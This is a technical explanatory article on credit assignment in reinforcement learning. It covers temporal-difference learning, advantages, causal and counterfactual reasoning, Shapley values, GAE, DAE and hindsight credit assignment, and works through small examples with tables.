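# Temporal-difference, causal and Shapley credit assignment in reinforcement learning

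## The credit assignment problem and the concepts needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The aim is to find a rule of behaviour that earns as much reward as possible over time. The reward often comes late. A chess program may receive a reward only at the end of the game, for a win or a loss, and that number doesn't show which moves mattered. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action contributed to a later result.

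Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961 as distributing credit for a success "among the many decisions that were involved" (quoted in Li, Lee and Bareinboim, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, 2026). He thought that if winning a game took a million decisions, giving each one a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were largely independent. He also thought that machines whose decisions were largely independent could not solve much.

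Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to write computer programs 64 instructions long. It generated instructions at random, and whenever the resulting program worked, it made each instruction more likely to appear again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding them individually is bound to go badly. Following Allen Newell, he favoured breaking a task into subgoals and reinforcing each one when the machine reached it, which helps if somebody knows what the subgoals are.

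Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They call this temporal credit assignment because the decisions form a sequence in time. Two related problems are structural credit assignment, which gives credit to the individual parameters of a neural network, and multi-agent credit assignment, which gives it to the members of a team. According to the survey, researchers seldom discuss what credit is mathematically, and most methods use the reward that an agent can expect after an action as a stand-in for it.

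### Training an agent and explaining what it did

The vagueness may arise partly because people want credit assignment for two purposes that have different requirements. Li and colleagues mention both together, describing it as the way to get agents that are "efficient and explainable".

In training, credit is a signal for changing behaviour. Actions with positive credit become more likely and actions with negative credit less likely. The signal has to push behaviour in the right direction on average over many episodes, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. If a useless action gets credit in one lucky episode, later episodes will correct the mistake, but the agent needs more episodes when the credit is noisier.

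An explanation concerns one event. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from the question "Why did this outcome occur?" Somebody who asks that about a robot that has just dropped a glass gains nothing from hearing that the errors cancel out over a thousand runs. Lee and colleagues also point out that a why-question is incomplete until it names an alternative. In their example, the explanation for 2 percent economic growth in the United States depends on whether the listener expected 5 percent or is thinking of a country where the economy is shrinking. Credit for actions is incomplete in the same way, since "this move mattered" leaves open what the agent would have done instead.

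In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) observe that standard reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy but no explanation of it. They add that one can ask for an explanation of at least three things: what the agent does, what results it gets, and what results it predicts. A sound explanation of a predicted result may not explain the result the agent actually gets.

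### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states change, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes an action x in a state s. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and x. "Markov" here means that earlier history has no further effect.

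The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the first counts for about 0.35.

A return belongs to a single trajectory and contains whatever luck that trajectory had. To judge states and actions more steadily, reinforcement learning uses averages. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, x) is the expected return when the agent takes action x in state s and follows its policy afterwards. V is therefore the average of Q over the actions that the policy might choose, and the difference between the two is the advantage:

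V(s) = Σ π(x | s) Q(s, x), summing over the actions x

A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

The advantage compares an action's expected return with the average over the actions the policy would choose in that state, so the policy's average advantage in any state is zero. If an agent always makes the one correct move in some position, that move has an advantage of zero, however much depends on it. The same move would have a positive advantage for an agent that sometimes makes worse moves there. All three quantities change when the policy changes.

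Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods for estimating V and Q that move each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Li and colleagues set out the basic policy-gradient rule, which is the simplest use of credit in training. After an episode, the rule changes the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to the return that followed minus V. Subtracting V mostly reduces noise, and it does not bias the update because V depends only on the state. The policy improves even though the credit an action gets in any one episode may be badly wrong.

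### Seeing, doing and imagining

V and Q describe what happens on average after an action. The MDP vocabulary cannot express whether an action made the difference in the episode that actually took place, but a structural causal model can.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four ingredients:

- background variables, or noise, whose values come from outside the model;
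- the variables that the model accounts for;
- one function for each of those, which computes its value from its direct causes and its noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

Once the noise values are fixed, the model's functions determine every other variable. An intervention is represented by replacing the function for a variable with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

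A model of this kind separates three levels of causal question, following a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level is seeing, as in how many people who took aspirin lost their headache. The second is doing, as in whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. The third is imagining, as in whether my headache, which went after I took an aspirin, would have gone without it. This third kind of question is called a counterfactual, because it is about a world that did not occur, and it takes what did occur as given.

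The levels can disagree sharply. Bareinboim and colleagues model a drug for a dangerous disease. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients who show it. The drug helps the resistant patients and harms everyone else.

- Seeing: 74 percent of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32 percent of those who did not.
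- Doing: if everyone had to take the drug, 25 percent would survive. If nobody took it, 40 percent would.
- Imagining: of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it.

The first comparison makes the drug look like a lifesaver only because doctors gave it to people who were likely to survive anyway. The more instructive gap for credit assignment is between 25 percent and 2 percent. Both figures describe survival with the drug, but the second takes into account that the patient died untreated. Such a patient was very probably not resistant, and in this model the drug is fatal to patients without resistance. The calculation has three steps: use the recorded facts to narrow down the noise, change the action, and rerun the equations with the narrowed-down noise.

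Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the second level, since an agent tries actions and observes the results. They also prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. So an agent might play a million episodes, know V and Q to many decimal places, and still be unable in general to answer "would I have lost this game if I had castled earlier?" Answering that requires the structural equations, or an assumption that can replace them. Even the step from seeing to doing requires assumptions that ordinary statistics does not need (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*).

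Li and colleagues supply the equations by writing the MDP as a structural causal model. The next state and the reward are each a function of the current state, the action and a noise term. The action is a function of the state and a noise term that represents the policy's randomness. One can then take a recorded trajectory, change an action, hold the other factors fixed and compute the new return. Li and colleagues compare this to how chess masters review key positions after a game and analyse the moves they did not make.

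### Shares of a joint result

Counterfactuals about single actions do not by themselves divide credit among the actions. Suppose that a success needed two correct decisions. Changing either one alone loses the whole result, so each appears to deserve all the credit, and the total comes to twice what there was. The opposite happens when either of two causes would have been enough. Lee and colleagues describe a lawn that is wet because it rained and because a sprinkler was on. Removing either cause alone leaves the lawn wet, so neither appears to deserve any credit. This is the same problem Minsky had with single instructions, and the solution is to consider groups of actions together.

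Game theory already had a tool for this. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered players who achieve something jointly and have to divide the proceeds. Call the set of all n players N. A coalition C is any subset of N, and a function v gives the worth v(C) of what that coalition achieves. Now let the players join one by one, in some order. Each adds a certain amount to the worth of the group that is already there, and this amount is the player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value of player i is the average of i's marginal contribution over all possible orders:

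φᵢ = Σ ( |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of C come before i, because there are |C|! ways to arrange those members and (n − |C| − 1)! ways to arrange the players who come after i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to C.

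Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. A bill needs a simple majority, and parties vote as blocs. A coalition is a set of parties voting for the bill, worth 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can. In any joining order, the first party therefore adds 0, the second adds 1, and the third adds 0. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 and equal power over the vote, even though C has far fewer seats.

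The case for this particular average over others rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the worth of the full group minus the worth of the empty one.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same share.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
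- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The null-player condition does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues mistakenly write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all the players is efficient, symmetric and linear, but it gives null players a share. If party A has 51 seats and can pass any bill alone, the equal split still gives B and C a third each, while the Shapley value gives them zero. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists the null-player axiom separately. Some presentations, including the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, use only three axioms, but their efficiency axiom is stronger and already leaves null players with nothing. This matters for credit assignment because an equal split is the scheme Minsky doubted, in which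 each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit, and the null-player condition is the only one of the four axioms that excludes it.

The axioms do not specify v, so two researchers can accept all four and still assign different credit to the same action. The choice of v is obvious in the parliament example but much less obvious when the players are the actions in a trajectory. The agent has to do something at each step, so an action cannot simply be absent as a party can, and the researcher must decide what takes its place. Counterfactual Shapley values, which Lee and colleagues proposed and Li and colleagues apply to reinforcement learning, rest on one such decision. Beechey and colleagues apply the same formula to different players, the features of the state that the agent observes. Researchers also differ on whether the actions in a coalition are the ones kept or the ones replaced.

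The number of coalitions is also a practical difficulty, because it doubles with each added player and exceeds a million when the players are 20 decisions.

### A two-choice example

A very small task can show how the methods differ. The agent makes two choices, x1 and then x2, and each can be 0 or 1. The second state records x1, so x1 is available to the agent when it chooses x2. The reward is 1 if both choices are 1, and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting. The policy is uniform, so the agent picks 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 at each step. Only the agent's choices are random, since they determine the next state and the reward.

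The values are easiest to compute from the end backwards. After x1 = 1, the return is 1 if x2 = 1 and 0 if x2 = 0. These are the two Q values in that state, and V, their average, is 1/2. After x1 = 0, no reward is possible, so both Q values and V are 0. At the start, Q is therefore 1/2 for x1 = 1 and 0 for x1 = 0, so V is 1/4. This matches the probability that two fair coin tosses both come up heads.

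Subtracting V from Q gives the advantages. For the first choice they are 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4 if x1 = 1, and 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 if x1 = 0. For the second choice after x1 = 1 they are +1/2 and −1/2. After x1 = 0 both are 0. The four possible trajectories, each with probability 1/4, look like this:

| x1 | x2 | Return | Advantage of x1 | Advantage of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
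| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

In the successful trajectory, the second choice has twice the advantage of the first, although the reward depended equally on both. This is because each advantage is measured relative to the probability of success just before the choice. The first choice raised that probability from 1/4 to 1/2, and the second raised it from 1/2 to 1.

The first choice has the same advantage, +1/4, in the top two rows, though only the first of these episodes ended with the reward, because Q averages over everything that might come after x1. This is useful for training, since x1 = 1 was the right choice in both episodes and the agent should make it more often. If we use the advantages to explain why the second episode failed, we at least blame the right choice, x2.

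In every row, the two advantages sum to the return minus the starting value of 1/4, because the example's environment is deterministic. When rewards or transitions are random, chance also affects the return, and the advantages no longer account for all of its difference from the starting value.

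## How temporal-difference learning assigns credit

We could calculate the values behind the advantages in the two-choice example by hand because we knew the rules of the task. An agent usually doesn't know the rules, so it has to estimate V from experience. The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, averages the returns from many episodes played from a state. The estimates are correct on average but noisy, because each return depends on chance at every later step. The agent also learns nothing from an episode until it ends.

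Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, updates the estimates after every step. Its basic form, TD(0), works as follows. The agent leaves state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes the TD error δ and corrects its estimate for s:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The sum r + γ V(s′) estimates the same quantity as V(s), but it includes one step of real experience, so the update moves V(s) part of the way towards it. Researchers call this bootstrapping because one estimate helps to correct another. A positive TD error means the step went better than V(s) predicted. Many training algorithms use the TD error as the credit for the action just taken.

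### A chain of five states

Suppose an agent passes through five states, s₁ to s₅, always in that order. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving s₅ and nothing before that, with no discounting. In each state it chooses between two actions that have the same effect. Every state therefore has a true value of 1, and no action deserves credit.

Let all the estimates start at 0, with α = 1/2. In the first episode, the first four steps lead from one state with an estimate of 0 to another, with no reward, so their TD errors are 0. The last step has a TD error of 1, which raises V(s₅) to 1/2. In the second episode, the step from s₄ to s₅ has a TD error of 1/2, and V(s₄) rises to 1/4. The estimates after each episode are:

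| Episode | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) | V(s₄) | V(s₅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Value moves back one state per episode, so in a chain of a thousand states, V(s₁) would not change until the thousandth episode.

The TD errors, which are the credit for the five actions, spread back in the same way:

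| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Each row adds up to 1. Without discounting, the TD errors of an episode add up to the return minus the estimate for the first state, however wrong the estimates are, because the estimate for each state between the first and the terminal one is added once and subtracted once. In later episodes V(s₁) rises towards 1, so the total shrinks towards 0.

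### Eligibility traces and generalised advantage estimation

Moving credit back one step per episode is slow. The agent can instead wait n steps, add up the rewards it received, and then bootstrap from its value estimate for the state it has reached. Increasing n makes the update rely less on estimates that may be wrong, but adds noise. TD(λ) averages over all values of n instead of choosing one, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step.

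In practice, agents usually compute TD(λ) with eligibility traces. Each state has a trace e(s), which starts at 0. At every step, the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state at once:

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

With λ = 0.9, the first episode on the chain raises V(s₅) to 0.50, V(s₄) to 0.45, and so on back to 0.33 for V(s₁). Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0) again. When a neural network represents the values, the trace has one entry for each parameter, and the agent adds the gradient of the value to the trace instead of adding 1, as Pignatelli and colleagues describe.

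Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use the same weighting to estimate advantages. Their estimator, known as GAE, gives the action at step t its own TD error plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the action's own TD error remains. It has little noise but biases training if V is wrong. At λ = 1, the sum equals the discounted return from step t onwards minus V(sₜ). Training then moves in the right direction on average even if V is wrong, but each action's credit includes the effects of everything that happens afterwards.

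The two-choice example shows that noise. When the agent chooses x1 = 1 and then x2 = 0, the TD errors with correct values are +1/4 and −1/2, so GAE gives the first choice 1/4 − λ/2. This equals the choice's true advantage, +1/4, at λ = 0, but it is −1/4 at λ = 1. The first choice was correct but is penalized for the mistake that followed it, and only other episodes offset this penalty.

Schulman and colleagues tested different values of λ on simulated robots. A two-legged robot with ten actuated joints learned to run fastest with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Its training took 1,000 rounds of 50,000 steps, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time. They found the bias at λ = 0 prohibitively large. On the task of getting up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well.

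### After it, therefore because of it

An eligibility trace depends on how recently the agent visited a state, regardless of whether anything the agent did there mattered. In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths therefore argue that TD learning and eligibility traces rely on the fallacy *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, the assumption that one event caused another because it came first. Pignatelli and colleagues similarly list TD learning among the methods that use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause.

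The charge is fair only while the agent is still learning the values. In the first episode on the chain, the last action did nothing, yet it gets all the credit simply because the reward came next. Traces spread the credit over more actions but still give the largest share to the most recent one.

The criticism no longer holds once the values are correct. Every state in the chain then has a value of 1, so the first four TD errors are 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the last is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The last action therefore gets no credit, even though the reward follows it immediately.

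In the opposite case, an early action matters. Arumugam and Griffiths describe a standard test, the umbrella problem, in which the agent first decides whether to take an umbrella, then makes a long series of choices that have no effect, and at the end may get rained on. In a five-step version where it always rains, suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and receives a reward of 1 if it ends up dry and 0 if wet. The state records whether it has the umbrella. The correct value is 1/2 at the start, and in every later state it is 1 with the umbrella and 0 without it. With these values, the TD error is +1/2 or −1/2 for the first choice and 0 for the rest, so the first choice gets all the credit even though it is furthest from the reward.

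This takes many episodes. With TD(0), α = 1/2 and estimates that start at 0, taking the umbrella gets no credit until the fifth episode in which the agent takes it. After twelve such episodes, the estimate for the state just after taking it is 0.93, and the four pointless steps together get only 0.07 of credit in the next one. With a hundred steps, the first credit would arrive in the hundredth such episode. Arumugam and Griffiths present the umbrella problem as a case of inefficient learning, and they are right that TD learning is slow here, but wrong about the credit it eventually assigns. Still, an agent that is training a large neural network never has exactly correct values, and its policy keeps changing, so it always assigns some credit by recency.

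Discounting adds a preference for recency that more learning does not remove. It shrinks the credit for early actions that matter. With γ = 0.9, the advantage of taking the umbrella in the five-step umbrella problem falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. With a hundred steps it falls to about 0.000015, which an agent could hardly detect among the noise. Discounting does not give credit to irrelevant actions. In the first chain, also with γ = 0.9, the correct values rise from 0.66 at s₁ to 1 at s₅, but each TD error is still 0 because γ V(s′) equals V(s).

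Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, χ(l), which is the difference an action makes to the expected reward l steps later. The advantage is the discounted sum of these differences:

A = χ(0) + γ χ(1) + γ² χ(2) + …

Discounting makes the terms much beyond 1/(1 − γ) steps negligible. Their robots took a hundred steps per second, so with γ = 0.99 an action's effects faded from its credit after about a second. They aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward and use γ only to reduce noise. Any γ below 1 therefore biases the credit even if V is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only if V is wrong. If the designer does prefer earlier rewards, it is correct to give an action less credit for later ones.

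### The advantage as a causal effect

If correct values give irrelevant actions no credit, perhaps the advantage measures cause after all. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, argue that it does. They start from a common definition in statistics, under which the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and the outcome under another treatment. An agent often has more than two actions, so it isn't obvious which alternative to compare with. Pan and colleagues choose what would normally have happened, meaning the average over the policy's own choices. The effect of action x on a quantity Y in state s is then

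E[Y | s, x] − E[Y | s]

If Y is the return, the first term is Q and the second is V, so the effect is the advantage.

This formula contains only ordinary conditional averages, which normally don't measure the causal effect of an action. In the drug example in the previous section, such averages were misleading because the patients who got the drug were different from those who didn't. Pan and colleagues answer that they consider only environments that the agent observes fully, so no hidden factor can influence both the action and the return. Within a given state, the agent chooses by its own random draw, much as an experimenter assigns treatments by tossing a coin. The argument would fail if the agent saw only part of the state, or learned from a human whose reasons it couldn't see.

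Pignatelli and colleagues nevertheless class the advantage as not causal, because they use a stricter, information-theoretic measure of causal influence. The disagreement is therefore largely about definitions. Under Pan and colleagues' assumptions, the advantage is the average effect of an intervention, which puts it on the second of Pearl's three levels of causation. One drawback of comparing an action with the policy's average behaviour is that an action the policy always takes counts as having no effect.

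Pan and colleagues also argue that the advantage is easier to learn than Q. Their example is a chain of 128 states in which "up" earns 1, "down" earns 0, and both lead to the same next state. Without discounting, the Q value of going up in the first state is 64.5 if the agent chooses at random everywhere, and 128 if it always goes up later. The advantage of going up there, by contrast, depends only on the policy in the first state. More generally, if the expected value of the state at some later time doesn't depend on the action, rewards from then on don't affect the action's advantage. This happens when different routes pass through the same doorway, for instance, but not when each action leads to a separate branch.

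To test this on a less artificial task, Pan and colleagues trained an agent on a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They sampled 1,024 states and estimated Q and the advantage for all three actions after each of 50 policy updates, by playing out 128 episodes per action each time. The advantages changed less from one update to the next than the Q values did.

An agent cannot bootstrap advantages from later advantages as it can bootstrap values from later values. Suppose the agent goes "up" or "down" for no immediate reward and reaches a state with only one action, which gives a reward of 1 after "up" and 0 after "down". The only action available in a state always has an advantage of 0. Both first choices are therefore followed by a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, and the agent cannot learn from these that "up" was better.

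Direct Advantage Estimation, or DAE, gets round this by fitting the advantages of a whole episode together. It looks for a starting value V̂ and advantages Â that make the average of

( G − V̂(s₁) − Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Âₜ )²

as small as possible, with the condition that the policy's average advantage in each state is 0. Pan and colleagues call this learning to distribute the return instead of predicting it. In the two-choice example, the four trajectories give four equations. Their only solution is a starting value of 1/4, advantages of ±1/4 for the first choice, and advantages of ±1/2 and 0 for the second, exactly as before. Pignatelli and colleagues write that DAE needs complete episodes, but this is true only of its basic form. Pan and colleagues also give a version that stops after n steps and uses an estimated value for the rest.

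On the 128-state chain, where the true advantages are known, DAE's estimates came close to them, while those of GAE with λ = 0.95 remained inaccurate. GAE produced the better policy early in training, but DAE overtook it later. Pan and colleagues attribute the slow start to the fact that DAE relies entirely on a network that is very inaccurate at first. They also report that DAE did better than GAE on most of the video games they tried with PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

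### Skill and luck

In a deterministic environment like the two-choice example, the advantages along a trajectory add up to the return minus the starting value. When chance also affects the outcome, the sum needs another term, which Pan and Schölkopf (2024) provide in *Skill or Luck?*. In their opening example, two people pick lottery numbers and one of them wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the winner's choice deserves no more credit than the loser's.

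Start with the TD error at step t, using correct values:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Now let V̄ₜ be the expected value of the next state after the agent has acted but before the environment has moved. Adding and subtracting γ V̄ₜ gives

δₜ = ( rₜ + γ V̄ₜ − V(sₜ) ) + γ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − V̄ₜ )

The reward here depends only on the state and the action, so rₜ + γ V̄ₜ is Q, and the first bracket is the advantage Aₜ. The second bracket, Bₜ, is how much better or worse the actual next state is than the average next state. A TD error with correct values is therefore one skill term plus one discounted luck term:

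δₜ = Aₜ + γ Bₜ

Multiply each TD error by γᵗ⁻¹ and add them all up. Every value except the first cancels, which leaves G − V(s₁), and so

G = V(s₁) + Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ( Aₜ + γ Bₜ )

The return is the sum of the starting value, a skill term for each action, and a luck term for each state transition. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as a second player, "nature", that chooses each next state. The luck term Bₜ is then nature's advantage, and it averages 0, as the agent's advantage does.

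To see the split in numbers, change the umbrella problem so that it rains only half the time, again without discounting. Taking the umbrella guarantees a reward of 1, and leaving it gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The starting value is 3/4. The pointless steps contribute nothing, so the skill term belongs to the first choice and the luck term to the weather:

| Choice | Weather | Return | Starting value | Skill | Luck |
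|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Rain | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Take | Dry | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Leave | Dry | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| Leave | Rain | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The first three episodes have the same return, but in the third the agent made the worse choice and got lucky. Neither the raw return nor the average over a few episodes can distinguish these cases.

"Skill" is a generous name for a term that includes the agent's own random choices. A more serious limitation is that leaving the umbrella gets −1/4 in both of the last two rows, because the skill term measures the effect on expected return, averaged over the weather. Taking the umbrella would have made no difference on the dry day, but it would have changed the result from 0 to 1 on the rainy day. Someone asking why the agent got wet needs to know the effect on that rainy day, not the average.

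The equation for G holds for every trajectory, whichever policy produced it. Pan and Schölkopf's Off-policy DAE uses this to learn about the current policy from episodes recorded under earlier policies. Plain DAE has no luck term and can estimate values incorrectly from such data. In one of their examples, the agent has an even chance of reaching a state where "up" gives a reward of 1 and "down" gives 0. If the current policy goes up 90 percent of the time, the starting value is 0.45. By their formula, plain DAE would estimate it as 0.34 from unlimited data in which the agent went up only half the time.

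For a larger test they used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and compared four ways of learning from stored episodes. The first, "uncorrected", ignores both skill and luck terms and simply adds up the rewards over a stretch of old play. DAE includes the skill terms, and Off-policy DAE includes both. Tree Backup is an older method that corrects for actions the current policy might not have taken. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, with 20 repetitions for each setting, and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. These are the average scores when the methods used stretches of 32 steps:

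| Game | Random transitions? | Uncorrected | DAE | Off-policy DAE | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Yes | 2.0 | 215.4 | 268.9 | 39.0 |
| Freeway | Yes | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 | 5.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 4.0 | 821.6 | 1,225.3 | 266.2 |
| Breakout | No | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders | No | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |

Adding the skill terms made a large difference in every game. Adding the luck terms helped further in all three games with random transitions and made no clear difference in Breakout. They also helped in Space Invaders, where the theory predicts no benefit. Pan and Schölkopf suspect that this is because the agent can't see the full state of that game, so some events look random to it. Tree Backup did best in the two deterministic games but did much worse than either form of DAE in the others.

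The scores measure how well the agents played, and only indirectly whether the skill and luck estimates were accurate. Estimating the luck terms also increased training time from 2 hours to about 15. How lucky a transition was depends on what else could have happened, so Off-policy DAE trains a second neural network to model the environment's transitions.

### A Markov state, enough visits and no causal model

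TD learning needs no such model, but it depends on the state containing everything relevant to the future. Another of Pan and Schölkopf's examples shows the benefit of relying on this. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, where the agent wins or loses. Suppose the agent has started from state 1 in 99 episodes and won 50 of them, and has started from state 2 once and lost. Monte Carlo estimation puts the value of state 2 at 0. TD(0), run repeatedly over the same data until its estimates settle, gives 0.5, because it bases the value of state 2 on the outcomes of all 100 episodes that passed through state 3.

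That only makes sense if it doesn't matter how the agent got to state 3. Suppose it always rains in the umbrella problem, and the later states no longer record whether the agent has the umbrella. Their average value is then 1/2, the same as at the start, so the first choice has a TD error of 0 and the last, pointless step gets +1/2 or −1/2. This is the *post hoc* mistake again, and more experience doesn't correct it. GAE with λ = 1 avoids it on average because it compares the actual return with V. The first choice then correctly gets +1/2 or −1/2. The pointless choices get the same amounts in any one episode, but these cancel out over many episodes.

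TD learning also needs enough visits to each state. When the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and follows a fixed policy, TD(0) converges to the correct values if the agent keeps returning to every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The chain example uses a constant α of 1/2, and its estimates settle only because nothing in the chain is random. In the umbrella problem, the same α would keep V(s₁) rising and falling with the coin tosses. Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. Pignatelli and colleagues note that values can diverge when an agent combines neural networks with bootstrapping and data from other policies.

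The agent only needs to act and record what follows. It doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities, let alone its structural equations. Two environments with the same transition probabilities and rewards therefore give it the same V, Q and advantages, even if they differ in what would have happened had the agent acted differently in a recorded episode.

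## Credit from hindsight and from learned models of the return

A TD agent cannot credit an early action for a later reward until its value estimates for all the states in between have changed. But once an episode is over, the agent can use the full recording to relate an action at step 3 directly to a reward at step 300. Hindsight methods do this by estimating how much more likely an action looks given what followed. Return decomposition trains a network to predict the return from the recording, then divides the prediction among the steps.

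### The probability of an action, given the outcome

Suppose an agent goes left on 20 percent of its visits to a junction, but on 60 percent of the visits that later lead to a treasure. Going left then seems to deserve some credit for the treasure, however many steps later the agent reaches it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) turned this comparison into a family of training methods known as HCA.

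Let h(x | s, s′) be the probability that the agent took action x in state s, given that it later reached state s′. HCA divides this by π(x | s), the policy's probability of taking x in s. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of reaching s′ after taking x in s, divided by the average probability of reaching s′ from s under the policy. At the junction the ratio is 3, so the treasure is three times as likely after going left as it is on average. If an action doesn't change the probability of reaching s′, the ratio is 1.

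The advantage can then be written as

A(s, x) = r(s, x) − r̄(s) + E[ Σ γᵏ ( h(x | s, sₖ) / π(x | s) − 1 ) rₖ ]

Here sₖ and rₖ are the state and reward k steps later, with k starting at 1, and the average runs over episodes in which the agent follows its policy from s. A later reward adds nothing to the sum when its ratio is 1. The first two terms compare the action's expected immediate reward with the policy's average, r̄(s). *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the agent has to estimate the immediate reward separately because the ratio covers only later steps.

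In the two-choice example, the reward comes in the state that records x1 = 1. Every episode that reached this state began with x1 = 1, so h is 1, π is 1/2 and the ratio is 2. The successful episode gives a credit of +1 to x1 = 1 and −1 to x1 = 0, which the agent didn't choose. The other three episodes have no reward, so they give no credit. Averaged over all four episodes, the credits are +1/4 and −1/4, which are the advantages.

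The agent has to learn h, which is an ordinary classification task in which it is given a state and a later state and predicts the action taken in the first. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than learning to predict the environment, since there are usually far fewer actions than states. The classifier can also relate two steps any distance apart without passing values through the steps between them.

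A second version of HCA conditions on the return G instead of a later state. The credit for the action taken is

( 1 − π(x | s) / h(x | s, G) ) G

This version needs no value function and no reward model, only a classifier that guesses the action from the state and the return.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with standard policy-gradient training on three small tasks, averaging each result over 100 runs. In the first task, the agent could take a shortcut to the goal from every state of a chain. The standard method and HCA each estimated the shortcut's value from 1,000 episodes. HCA was more accurate when the agent rarely took the shortcut, because it could also use the episodes in which the agent didn't take it.

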